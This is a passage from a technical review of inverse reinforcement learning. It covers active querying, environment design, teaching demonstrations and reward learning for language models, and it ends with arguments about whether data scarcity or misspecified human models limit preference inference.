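This is the first such guarantee for active IRL with a demonstrator who makes mistakes, but it is very loose. For a town with 100 locations, four actions and δ = 0.1, the bound is more than two billion queries, and with 40 actions it is almost 30 million times as large. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting points, a variant that gives more weight to states the learner visits often reached ε = δ = 0.1 with about 50 queries. The plain version did about as well as the older value-at-risk rule. All the tests used grid worlds with a handful of moves, so they don't show how the number of queries actually needed grows with the number of actions.

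### A sure thing or a gamble

Choosing different starting points cannot distinguish between reward functions that produce the same behaviour everywhere in an environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) therefore let the experimenter change the environment itself. They assume that the demonstrator always acts optimally and that rewards depend only on the state.

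The experimenter finds the best and worst states with knockout tournaments. In each pair of states, one action keeps the demonstrator in its current state and the other moves it to the partner state, so its choice shows which state has the higher reward. The experimenter then pairs the winners with each other to find the best state, and runs a similar tournament among the losers to find the worst. The experimenter sets the reward of the best state to 1 and that of the worst to 0.

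Every other state then gets a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. One action stays there for good. The other leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p, and the demonstrator remains wherever the gamble ends. The gamble is worth p per step, so a demonstrator who stays must value the state at p or more. Suppose a café has a true reward of 0.7:

| Question | Chance of the best state | Choice | Possible rewards for the café |
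|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Café | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 75% | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 62.5% | Café | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 68.75% | Café | 0.688 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 71.9% | Gamble | 0.688 to 0.719 |

Each question halves the range, so narrowing it to a width of ε takes log₂(1/ε) questions, or seven for ε = 0.01 and ten for ε = 0.001. If the experimenter sees the demonstrator's whole policy in every environment, the searches for all states can run at the same time. A town with 100 states then needs about 21 environments, seven for each tournament and seven for the gambles. An experimenter who sees only one choice at a time needs just under 900 choices. A larger action set doesn't change these numbers, because the procedure uses two actions and the experimenter can make the rest copies of them.

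Only the unit and the zero point of the reward remain unknown. Amin and Singh regard these as a matter of representation, like the choice between dollars and cents, because they never affect what a demonstrator who always acts optimally does.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) avoid the tournaments by letting the experimenter add known bonuses to states. A binary search for the bonus that makes the demonstrator indifferent then takes on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. They also consider a learner that cannot choose its tasks and sees a demonstration only after performing more than ε worse than the demonstrator would have. With d features, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. Each mistake shrinks the region of possible weights by at least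 a fixed fraction, so the bound does not depend on the number of available policies.

The binary search is fragile if the demonstrator is soft-optimal. As the search approaches the true value, the two options become almost equally good, so the answers become almost random. If their long-run values differ by 0.02 and β is 0.1, the driver picks the better one only 55% of the time. The experimenter would have to repeat that question about 270 times for the majority answer to be right 95% of the time.

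### Choosing among available environments

Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume that a learner can arrange the demonstrator's environment at will. They also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Out of every ten random mazes, a greedy rule picked the one likely to rule out the most candidate reward functions. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of picking mazes at random. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5 even for the best of 100 mazes. Using several environments therefore helped much more than choosing them well.

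Cao and colleagues showed that, with a soft-optimal demonstrator, two sufficiently different environments usually determine the reward up to an added constant. The true reward must fit the formula for compatible rewards in both environments, with a separate function f for each. Setting the two versions equal gives S × A equations, one for each state-action pair, in 2S unknowns. With two actions, there are as many equations as unknowns, and more actions add more equations. But if the environments differ at only one junction, most of the equations are redundant and most of the ambiguity remains.

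*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) gave the first guarantee for a learner who chooses such environments from a fixed list. The reward is linear in d features, and the learner knows the temperature. For each environment, the learner computes how much a small change in each combination of reward weights would alter the demonstrator's behaviour. If changing a combination has no effect on behaviour, demonstrations from that environment contain no evidence about it. The learner adds up this information over the demonstrations so far and picks the environment that would add the most information about combinations whose total is still low. For example, if earlier trips have shown how the driver feels about tolls but not about scenery, the learner picks a town where scenery affects the choice of route.

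The calculation requires a rough estimate of the reward, so the learner first cycles through all the environments as a warm-up. After n demonstrations, one per round, the loss in the worst environment on the list is at most of order d⋆d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and d⋆ is the effective dimension from the analysis of linear rewards, taken over all the environments. The length of the list affects only the warm-up, which must use at most half of the demonstrations. If the learner kept cycling through the list instead, the bound would have the number of environments in place of d, making it ten times as large for ten features and 100 environments. An environment that is not on the list may have a further loss from preferences that none of the listed environments reveal, and more demonstrations cannot reduce this loss.

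Villin and colleagues tested this on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available environments. The available environments either all differed from each other about equally or included some near-duplicates and some unlike all the rest. The table shows the loss, multiplied by 100, in the worst of 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations.

| How the learner picked environments | Equally different | Unequally different |
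|---|---|---|
| Most information, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Most information, after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Careful selection helps when many environments are redundant, but hardly matters when each one provides new information. The benefit was largest with 100 random mazes, where the version without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The guarantee does not cover that version. With a warm-up that used a third of the budget, the method caught up only after about 60 demonstrations.

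### Environment design

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) introduces the environment-design method in the table. The learner keeps a set of plausible rewards. For each environment, it finds the policy with the smallest average loss across these rewards, then it picks the environment where this smallest loss is largest. This avoids using demonstrations to learn preferences that would not affect performance in any available environment.

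In the main example, a simulated demonstrator walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, the learner only finds out about the nearest goal. With this method, the learner blocked routes and moved obstacles, and after three mazes with two demonstrations each, it had located all three goals and all the lava strips. Three random mazes were not enough to locate them all.

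The results were less clear in four continuous control tasks with 50 demonstrations each, scored so that 100 matches the demonstrator. In new environments, designed selection beat random selection by 71 to 53 in a maze and by 69 to 53 with a swimming robot, but did no better with a hopping robot (52 to 56) or a running one (35 to 40). Learning from a single environment scored 52 in the maze, 44 with the swimming robot, 34 with the hopping robot and 16 with the running one, so in the last two tasks the whole improvement came from training in varied environments. Behavioural cloning scored 130 with the swimming robot, where the changes to the environment hardly mattered. Designed selection has no guarantee on the number of demonstrations it needs, and the number of policies it must train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

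Kleine Buening and colleagues consider it a waste to collect a demonstration in a maze where the demonstrator cannot reach any goal. But the method of Villin and colleagues often selected such mazes, because a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders evenly in them, which shows that the ordinary cells are all worth the same.

### Teaching as a covering problem

A teacher who knows the reward can work out which constraints the learner needs and then look for the fewest demonstrations that supply them all. This is the set cover problem: covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. In Brown and Niekum's SCOT algorithm, the teacher derives all the half-space constraints of the optimal policy and drops the redundant ones. The teacher then generates demonstrations from every starting state and repeatedly picks the one that covers the most constraints still missing.

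In random 9 × 9 grid worlds with eight features, an average of 17 state-action pairs was enough for the learner to act correctly in more than 99% of states. An older method by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of possible reward weights, stopped after five to eight pairs, and the learner chose wrong actions in 19% to 31% of states. The method stops too early when the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state. Together, the two constraints confine the weights to a plane, which has zero volume, so the method stops even though the plane still contains many different rewards.

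Greedy selection does not always find the smallest set of demonstrations. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) shows that, for a learner that clones behaviour with a linear model, finding the smallest set is in general as hard as set cover, a problem with no known efficient exact algorithm. With A actions, greedy selection needs at most log(A − 1) times as many demonstrations as the smallest set, or about 4.6 times as many for 100 actions. The logarithm appears because one demonstrated action can cover up to A − 1 constraints.

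A learner cannot run SCOT because it does not know the reward, but SCOT provides a benchmark for active IRL. In 100 random grid worlds, Brown and Niekum found that querying the states with the highest action entropy ended up no better than querying states at random, while the value-at-risk rule came close to SCOT's selection.

### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops

A person can also teach by saying which of two trajectories is better, correcting a robot's trajectory or pressing a stop button. Larian, Lin and colleagues compared these with demonstrations in a small grid world with two features, in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026). They drew between 1 and 20 random queries of each type and measured the share of possible reward weights that remained. At every number of queries, demonstrations left the smallest share, followed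 by comparisons, corrections and stops. By 15 to 20 queries, comparisons had almost caught up with demonstrations, while corrections and stops had levelled off.

At first, demonstrations rule out the most candidate rewards, because each one contains many constraints, whereas a comparison, a correction or a stop supplies only one. With unlimited queries, however, comparisons rule out the most. Someone who always eats the muffin never reveals whether they prefer cake to soup, but an observer can ask them to compare the two. Corrections compare only trajectories with the same starting point, and stops compare only carrying on with staying put.

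The budgets were equal in the number of queries, but a person may need ten minutes to demonstrate a task and ten seconds to compare two recordings of it. Setting equal time budgets instead could reverse the ranking. The ranking also depends on the task. In a second set of grid worlds, where lava carried by far the largest penalty, random stops taught the learner more than random comparisons, because the stops came just before the robot entered the lava.

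Larian and colleagues also extended SCOT to several environments. Their teacher first picks a few environments that together contain all the needed constraints, then picks the feedback within them. With demonstrations, about five of the 50 environments were enough, and the learned rewards led to almost no loss in ten held-out environments. Spreading the same number of queries at random left a clear loss. The teacher knew the true reward from the start, so these results show how little feedback can be enough but not how much a learner would have to ask for.

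### Real people in contrived situations

These methods reduce the number of demonstrations needed only where the environment is easy to change. Villin and colleagues give the examples of a robotics laboratory that varies the weight of objects and a driving simulator that varies road conditions. Rerouting a real road to learn about one commuter is impractical, but an observer can wait for roadworks to change the available routes.

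All the experiments used simulated demonstrators that followed the assumed model even in odd environments, but people may not. Kahneman and Tversky found in the 1970s that many people give extra weight to a certain outcome over a probable one. If a driver treats a 70% chance as if it were 60%, the gamble procedure will record a café worth 0.6 as 0.7, and further questions will make the wrong value more precise without correcting it. In a maze with no way to the goal, a person might search for a hidden door or give up, and a learner whose model predicts that people wander evenly would wrongly infer a preference from either behavior. Villin and colleagues prove that a wrong model of the demonstrator adds an error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the assumed optimum. That shortfall may be largest in the environments that look most informative in theory.

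The teacher must also know how the learner interprets demonstrations. SCOT's guarantee assumes demonstrations without mistakes and covers several common learners. But a learner that estimates the strength of preferences from the demonstrator's mistakes will infer from a set with no mistakes that every preference is extremely strong.

A learner can also take into account that a teacher chose its demonstrations. Brown and Niekum built a learner that favours rewards under which the demonstrations are both optimal and well chosen for teaching. It considers a reward less likely if a teacher would have chosen a different demonstration to convey it. In a simulated ball-sorting task, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL, but those demonstrations did come from a teacher. Given recordings of a commuter simply driving to work, it would wrongly treat every road the commuter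 didn't take as a deliberate omission.

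## Language models as a case with a very large action set

Language models, which power chatbots, produce text one token at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary that may contain 100,000 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. By comparison, a driver at a junction has three or four options. Developers train these models partly on good answers to sample prompts, and each answer is a demonstration by a writer with a very large action set.

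### Tokens or whole answers as actions

*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. The process stops at an end token or a length limit. People usually judge the complete answer, so the reward is zero until the last token. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the number of actions as about a million for language models, compared with about ten for Atari video games and 100 for board games.

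With 100,000 tokens to choose from at each of 500 steps, there are 10^2500 possible answers. Every partial text is a separate state, and hardly any long text occurs twice. A bound that grows in proportion to the number of states, S, is therefore useless here unless the learner assumes some structure.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, find it more useful to treat the whole answer as a single action. The problem then has one step, and A is 10^2500.

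The two views differ in what demonstrations can reveal. Under the soft-optimal model, the rewards compatible with a policy are f(s) + β log π(a|s) − γ E[f(s′)], for any function f. Take γ = 1, set f to zero for finished texts and add up the rewards of all the tokens in an answer y to a prompt x. Each intermediate f then appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

total reward of y = f(x) + β log π(y|x)

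The remaining unknown is one constant per prompt, which does not affect which answer is better. With unlimited demonstrations from a soft-optimal writer, an observer could therefore rank all the answers to a prompt, but would still have no evidence about how to divide the credit for an answer among its tokens.

### Why the count is misleading

The factor A in Metelli and colleagues' bound came from having to find out where each action leads. With a language model, the learner needs no environment samples for this, because choosing a token always adds that token to the text. The learner can also return to any partial text and try other continuations, which takes only computing time.

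A pretrained model also gives a negligible probability to almost all of the 10^2500 sequences, which are gibberish. Many methods make use of this by assuming that the demonstrator's policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training, and Z(x) is the normaliser. The reward now only has to account for how the demonstrator differs from the reference model. Without π_ref, an answer would need a reward about 5,756β higher than every other answer's to be chosen half the time. With π_ref, an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million needs a reward only about 14β higher.

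The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model too. It represents "glad" and "happy" in similar ways, so what it learns about one carries over to the other. This has the same effect as assuming that neighbouring steering angles have similar values.

Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the number of possible answers. If the true reward belongs to a finite class ℛ and the demonstrated answers are always optimal, about log|ℛ|/ε demonstrations are enough to learn a policy within ε of the best. They estimated that the bound for an older method with a similar aim, adapted to this setting, would include the logarithm of the number of answers, which is about 5,756 here. Their own bound has no such factor, but it is still far larger than the number of demonstrations used in practice. A reward model with N 32-bit parameters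 makes log|ℛ| as large as 32N bits, so with a billion parameters the bound calls for billions of demonstrations, whereas the experiments below use thousands.

### One answer shown, many others just as good

A maths problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in wording, but a data set may contain just one of them. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail in such cases, no matter how many demonstrations there are.

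Suppose a question has 20 possible answers and the demonstrator always gives the same one. The learner considers two marking schemes. The right one accepts the demonstrated answer and ten others, and the wrong one accepts the demonstrated answer and the remaining nine. If the learner assumes that the demonstrator picks at random among the correct answers, each demonstration has a probability of 1/11 under the right scheme and 1/10 under the wrong one. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the wrong scheme, and each further demonstration favors it more. A learner that picks at random from the answers this scheme accepts is right one time in ten. Repeating the demonstrated answer would work for this question, but not for questions without a demonstration.

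The algorithm of Joshi and colleagues gives every candidate reward a starting weight of 1. For each new question, it picks the answer whose supporting candidates have the most total weight. It then receives a demonstration of a correct answer, but no information about whether its own answer was also correct. It discards the candidates under which the demonstrated answer is wrong, and doubles the weight of those under which the demonstrated answer is correct but its own is wrong. The weight of the true reward doubles with every mistake, but the total weight never rises, so with a million candidates the algorithm can make at most about 20 mistakes. A simple majority vote among the candidates that fit the demonstrations could make almost 500,000.

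The result shows what demonstrations make possible in principle, since no computer could search all 10^2500 answers for the one with the most weight. The algorithm also learns only to answer well and does not recover the reward, which Joshi and colleagues consider impossible from demonstrations alone.

### Learning a reward from written answers

The usual way to train on written demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each demonstrated token given the text before it. Sun and van der Schaar point out that this is behavioural cloning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that IRL can have the same objective, with the added condition that the policy must be optimal for some reward in the class. If the class contains every possible reward, this condition rules out no policy.

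Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, use this formulation. To increase the likelihood of the demonstrations, they change the parameters θ of the reward in the direction

E_demonstrations[∇r(x, y)] − E_policy[∇r(x, y)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. For a linear reward this is the maximum-entropy gradient. A sample of the model's own answers stands in for the second average.

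In practice, training alternates between two steps. First, the language model answers each prompt x, and the reward model learns to score the demonstrated answer y above the language model's answer y′ by minimising −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Second, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores without moving too far from the reference model. The two steps then repeat with new answers from the updated language model.

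The language model's own answers serve as rejected alternatives, although the demonstrator never saw them. If one of them is as good as the demonstrated answer, the reward model learns a preference that the demonstrator may not have. Freedman and colleagues studied this error, which becomes more likely as the language model improves.

In their first experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter one. After supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o rated the small model's summaries above the large model's 24% of the time. IRL raised this to 33%. The large model had been trained on human preference data, so the demonstrations indirectly reflected comparisons people had already made.

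The second experiment used the UltraChat dialogue dataset and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The main baseline was SPIN, which also pairs demonstrations with the model's own outputs but has no separate reward model. The table shows each method's dialogue score on MT-Bench, out of 10, and the accuracy of its reward on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

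| Model | Dialogue | Reward accuracy, average | Reward accuracy, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.37 | 55.9% | 62.2% |
| SPIN, first round | 6.16 | 43.8% | 61.7% |
| SPIN, second round | 3.29 | 38.9% | 52.0% |
| IRL, first round | 6.33 | 68.5% | 50.2% |
| IRL, second round | 6.60 | 69.8% | 48.9% |

The average score on six other benchmarks rose from 60.0% to 62.8% with IRL but ended at 59.8% with SPIN. The learned reward was much better than the starting model at judging chat and reasoning, but on safety it did no better than guessing. Ordinary dialogues probably contain little evidence about when to refuse a request.

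### Rewards for reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Countless chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so maximum likelihood training on the answers alone would require summing the probabilities of all those chains. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids this sum by learning a reward for the final answer only.

In RARO, a single language model plays two roles. As the policy, it generates reasoning and then an answer. As the critic, it compares the policy's answer with the expert's and labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward for identifying the expert's answer, the policy receives one when the critic picks the policy's answer instead, and both receive a partial reward for a tie. Without the tie option, a perfect policy would leave the critic guessing at random. Removing the option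 lowered the smallest model's accuracy on a maths test from 41.3% to 38.6%.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of general maths problems. For poetry, GPT-5 compared the model's poem with the expert's.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion |
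|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

Supervised fine-tuning used only the expert's answers here, so the model had no examples of reasoning to learn from. Cai and colleagues also tried having the untrained model generate a justification for each expert answer, then fine-tuning on both. This scored 48.6% on DeepMath but only 12.5% on Countdown.

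*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) made a closer comparison, because its method, R-AIRL, and supervised fine-tuning both learned from the expert's written reasoning. R-AIRL did better in seven of nine combinations of three models and three data sets. However, each comparison used the best of three versions of R-AIRL, which biases the results somewhat in its favor.

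The three versions differ in how often the reward model scores the text. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters solved 85.8% with one score at the end, 78.8% with a score every 15 tokens and 38.4% with a score for every token. Supervised fine-tuning reached 70.1%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the poor result with per-token scoring to the reward model's errors on individual tokens, which make the training signal noisy. The result is also consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the demonstrations did not determine how to divide credit among tokens. *rePIRL* (2026) describes another method for learning rewards for intermediate steps from expert reasoning, in maths and coding.

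### Eight features instead of a billion parameters

If the reward class is simple, IRL should have its greatest advantage over supervised fine-tuning when demonstrations are few. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses a reward with eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions and the length of the answer. With the features' squares and pairwise products, the reward has 44 weights, which a logistic classifier learns by separating demonstrated answers from the model's own.

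GPT-5.1 wrote half the demonstrations for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own reward. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the trained model's answer over that of the original 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, excluding ties.

| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| IRL | 64.6% | 72.1% |
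| Supervised fine-tuning, then IRL | 65.5% | 85.8% |

IRL alone was ahead with 500 demonstrations and behind with 4,000, as the theory would suggest. But the helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from a much larger model, with 27 billion parameters. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the original model to maximise the average of these two scores, without learning a reward from the demonstrations, it reached 72.4%. The success of IRL alone may therefore be due mainly to the scores.

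The demonstrations did make a difference after supervised fine-tuning. Maximising the two scores then lowered the result from 79.0% to 73.8%, while the learned reward raised it to 85.8%. With a Gemma model, maximising the two scores did better, giving 75.9% compared with 61.8% for the learned reward.

### Does the reward only detect the author?

A reward model trained to distinguish demonstrations from the language model's own answers may rely on typical verbs or formatting. Reinforcement learning would then teach the language model to sound like the demonstrator without improving its answers. Sun and van der Schaar raised this objection in 2024. It also applies when other language models wrote the demonstrations, as in many of these experiments.

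Sun and van der Schaar addressed this by leaving the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data. They first fine-tuned a model on the demonstrations, which were answers by GPT-4, then trained the reward model to prefer the model's answers after fine-tuning to its answers before. Because both sets of answers come from closely related models, the difference between them should mostly reflect what the model learned from the demonstrations. Answers selected with this reward were better than those selected with rewards trained directly on the demonstrations, as one would expect from the objection.

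GPT-4 then compared answers selected using the reward with ordinary answers from the fine-tuned model. It preferred the selected answers on 68% of harmlessness prompts and the ordinary ones on 18%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 93% and 3%. However, GPT-4 had also provided the demonstrations, so answers might have won merely by resembling its style. The comparison between the different rewards is more convincing because it used separate, publicly available reward models as judges.

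Choosing the best of several answers by the same model is a stricter test of a reward, because recognising the author doesn't help. Rewards in two studies passed this test, so they must have learned something about correctness. Cai and colleagues used their critic to run a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 49.1% to 57.9% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Fanconi and colleagues found that picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 cases, by up to 17.4 percentage points.

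Fanconi and colleagues designed their training data with the objection in mind. They counted the model's own reasoning as good if it reached the expert's final answer, and they added expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples. The good and bad examples therefore both included reasoning from the model and from the expert. This approach works well when the final answer is a number or a choice from a list, but it would be much harder to use for essays. In the cases where it works well, agreeing with the expert is almost the same as passing an answer check.

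The reward with eight features did less well on the stricter test. It scored a random demonstration above a random answer by another model 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it was used to pick the best of 16 answers by that model, the judge preferred the chosen answer to a random one only 58% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 answers were often too similar for the choice to matter much.

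Their reward also shows that a model can exploit a feature that identifies who wrote an answer. The first version gave longer answers higher scores. When Wiliński and colleagues kept this reward fixed during training, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, a demonstration outscored the model's answer only 8% of the time, and the model's win rate against the original model was 58.1%. Refitting the reward to the model's latest answers kept the average length near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8% win rate in the table. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7% for a fixed reward and 84.6% for a refitted one.

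### A few texts by one author

Sometimes the goal is to sound like the author, as when someone wants a language model to draft e-mails in their style. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) introduced DITTO, which adapts a model to one person using at most seven samples of their writing. The normalised win rate, measured relative to the result with one sample, was 5% with two samples, 11.9% with three and 15.4% with all seven, so most of the benefit came from the first few samples.

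A few samples can be enough because a text of 500 tokens contains 500 choices. If the author's true style makes each token 2% more probable than a rival style does, a single text multiplies the odds in favour of the true one by about 20,000. The learner still cannot tell from one letter of complaint whether its author always writes short sentences or only when angry. More letters of complaint would not settle the question, but a text written in a different mood, such as a birthday card, might.

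Wiliński and colleagues' later work adapts a single model to groups instead of individuals. With 250 demonstrations per audience, answers for adults were no better than the original model's after supervised fine-tuning, at 46.9%, but reached 68.2% with IRL alone. For children, supervised fine-tuning did better, at 68.6% compared with 60.8% for IRL alone. The children's reward reflects how GPT-5.1 writes for children, which may not be what children prefer.

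## Is shortage of data the main obstacle?

The argument that a shortage of data holds back preference learning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Informative demonstrations are scarce.
2. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the size of the problem.
3. A restricted class of rewards can remove this growth only by assuming the answer.
4. Sample efficiency is therefore the main limit on learning preferences from behaviour.

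Each of the three premises is true of only some problems. Even where all three are true, they do not show that shortage of data is the main obstacle, because a learner with unlimited demonstrations can still infer the wrong reward.

### Scarcity, size and structure

A shortage of data is most plausible for rare, skilled tasks, such as an operation that a surgeon performs once in a career. Data on everyday behaviour is plentiful, and Google had 110 million trips to learn from. But everyday behaviour is repetitive, so a commuter's thousandth drive along the same road adds little to the first hundred. Learners often lack variety in their data. In random mazes, a learner that picked its environments well needed far fewer demonstrations, whereas a million trips through a town where every scenic road has a toll contain no evidence about how drivers weigh scenery against tolls.

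The best support for the second premise is the lower bound of Belomestny and colleagues, which requires the number of observed choices to grow in proportion to the number of actions when the values of different actions are unrelated. The bound of Metelli and colleagues also has a large factor of the number of actions, but it counts environment samples, not demonstrations. When the reward is linear and outcomes are deterministic, the error depends on the number of features, not on the number of states or actions. The relevant size is therefore the number of independent quantities in the reward, which can be ten in a town with a million state-action pairs.

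The third premise has some force here, because someone has to choose those ten features. The observer who left out scenery concluded that the commuter enjoyed tolls. But assuming that a commuter cares about some mixture of ten features is much weaker than assuming a particular mixture. The learner still has to determine from the demonstrations whether the commuter hates tolls or hardly notices them. It can also test part of the assumption by predicting trips it has not seen, preferably in another town.

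Sample efficiency describes how fast the error falls as demonstrations accumulate. The level at which the error stops falling depends on other factors, most importantly the assumed link between what people want and what they do.

### Preferences and irrationality

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study a case with no shortage of data. The observer already knows the environment and the person's entire policy, so watching longer adds nothing. But the observer does not know how rational the person is. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

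Consider again the commuter who sits in a traffic jam every day. All these pairs produce the same behaviour:

| Planner | Reward | The commuter, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead but underestimates traffic | Arriving early | Wants to be early and misjudges the roads |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the commuter takes, 0 for the rest | Likes every turn for its own sake |
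| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the commuter takes, 0 for the rest | Hates every turn and always does the most hateful thing |
| Produces this policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Treats every reward as its opposite, then plans as in the first row | The negative of the reward in the first row | Wants to be late and gets it backwards |

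The fourth planner is compatible with any reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule any out. Observing the commuter in a second environment can reduce ordinary reward ambiguity, but it does not help here because each row can be extended to cover the commuter's behaviour in every town. Whatever a machine then does on the commuter's behalf, some reward that fits the commuter's behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half the largest possible loss.

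Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations, but that preference does not rule out the absurd pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to its reward yields the policy and takes one short instruction, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Adding a few lines to that program produces the pair in the second, third or fourth row, so these absurd pairs are among the simplest. A sensible pair, they argue, is longer because it must record every bias and its strength. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include that difference.

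The claim that sensible pairs are longer is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The last row of the table does not depend on it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols, so even if the sensible pair were the shortest, the reversed pair would be about as short. This result assumes a reasonable programming language, in which such basic operations are brief, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

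Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. A learner with a few of these built in might infer the rest from enough data. If this is right, demonstrations become useful only after someone has supplied those first few assumptions, which demonstrations cannot provide.

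### Models that are nearly right

Most IRL methods assume that people are optimal or soft-optimal. Nobody thinks this assumption is exactly true, so the practical question is how much a small error in it affects the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call an assumed model of behaviour ε-robust to another model if a learner that assumes the first always infers a reward within ε of the true one when the person actually follows the second.

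This requires a distance that reflects how rewards rank policies. Subtracting one table of rewards from another doesn't provide one, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes every entry but not the ranking, while a very small reward and its negative have almost the same entries but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore first remove the differences that don't affect the ranking. Their distance runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only if two rewards rank all policies alike. Using this distance, they conclude that even a slight error in the assumed model of behaviour can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

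This can happen with rare choices. Suppose a driver takes the main road on 99.899% of mornings, the coast road on 0.1% and the hill road on 0.001%. An observer who assumes a soft-optimal driver with β = 1 minute infers that the hill road is 4.6 minutes worse than the coast road. If the coast and hill percentages were swapped, the observer would infer the reverse, although the driver's behaviour would have changed on only about one morning in a thousand. If these rare trips are due to absent-mindedness, they reflect no preference. Observing more mornings would make the percentages exact but would not reveal whether the trips were absent-minded.

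The obvious remedy is to model people better. Most IRL methods assume a constant discount factor and indifference to risk, whereas psychologists have found that people give extra weight to immediate rewards and often avoid gambles. Skalse and Abate describe work that builds both findings into IRL. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and others, in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them. The model of behaviour could also be learned from data, but researchers who tried this in 2019 ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model will ever be free of error outside very narrow settings. How much each improvement helps therefore depends on how sensitive the inferred reward is to the remaining errors, and their results on that sensitivity are discouraging.

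### Demonstrators who fall short

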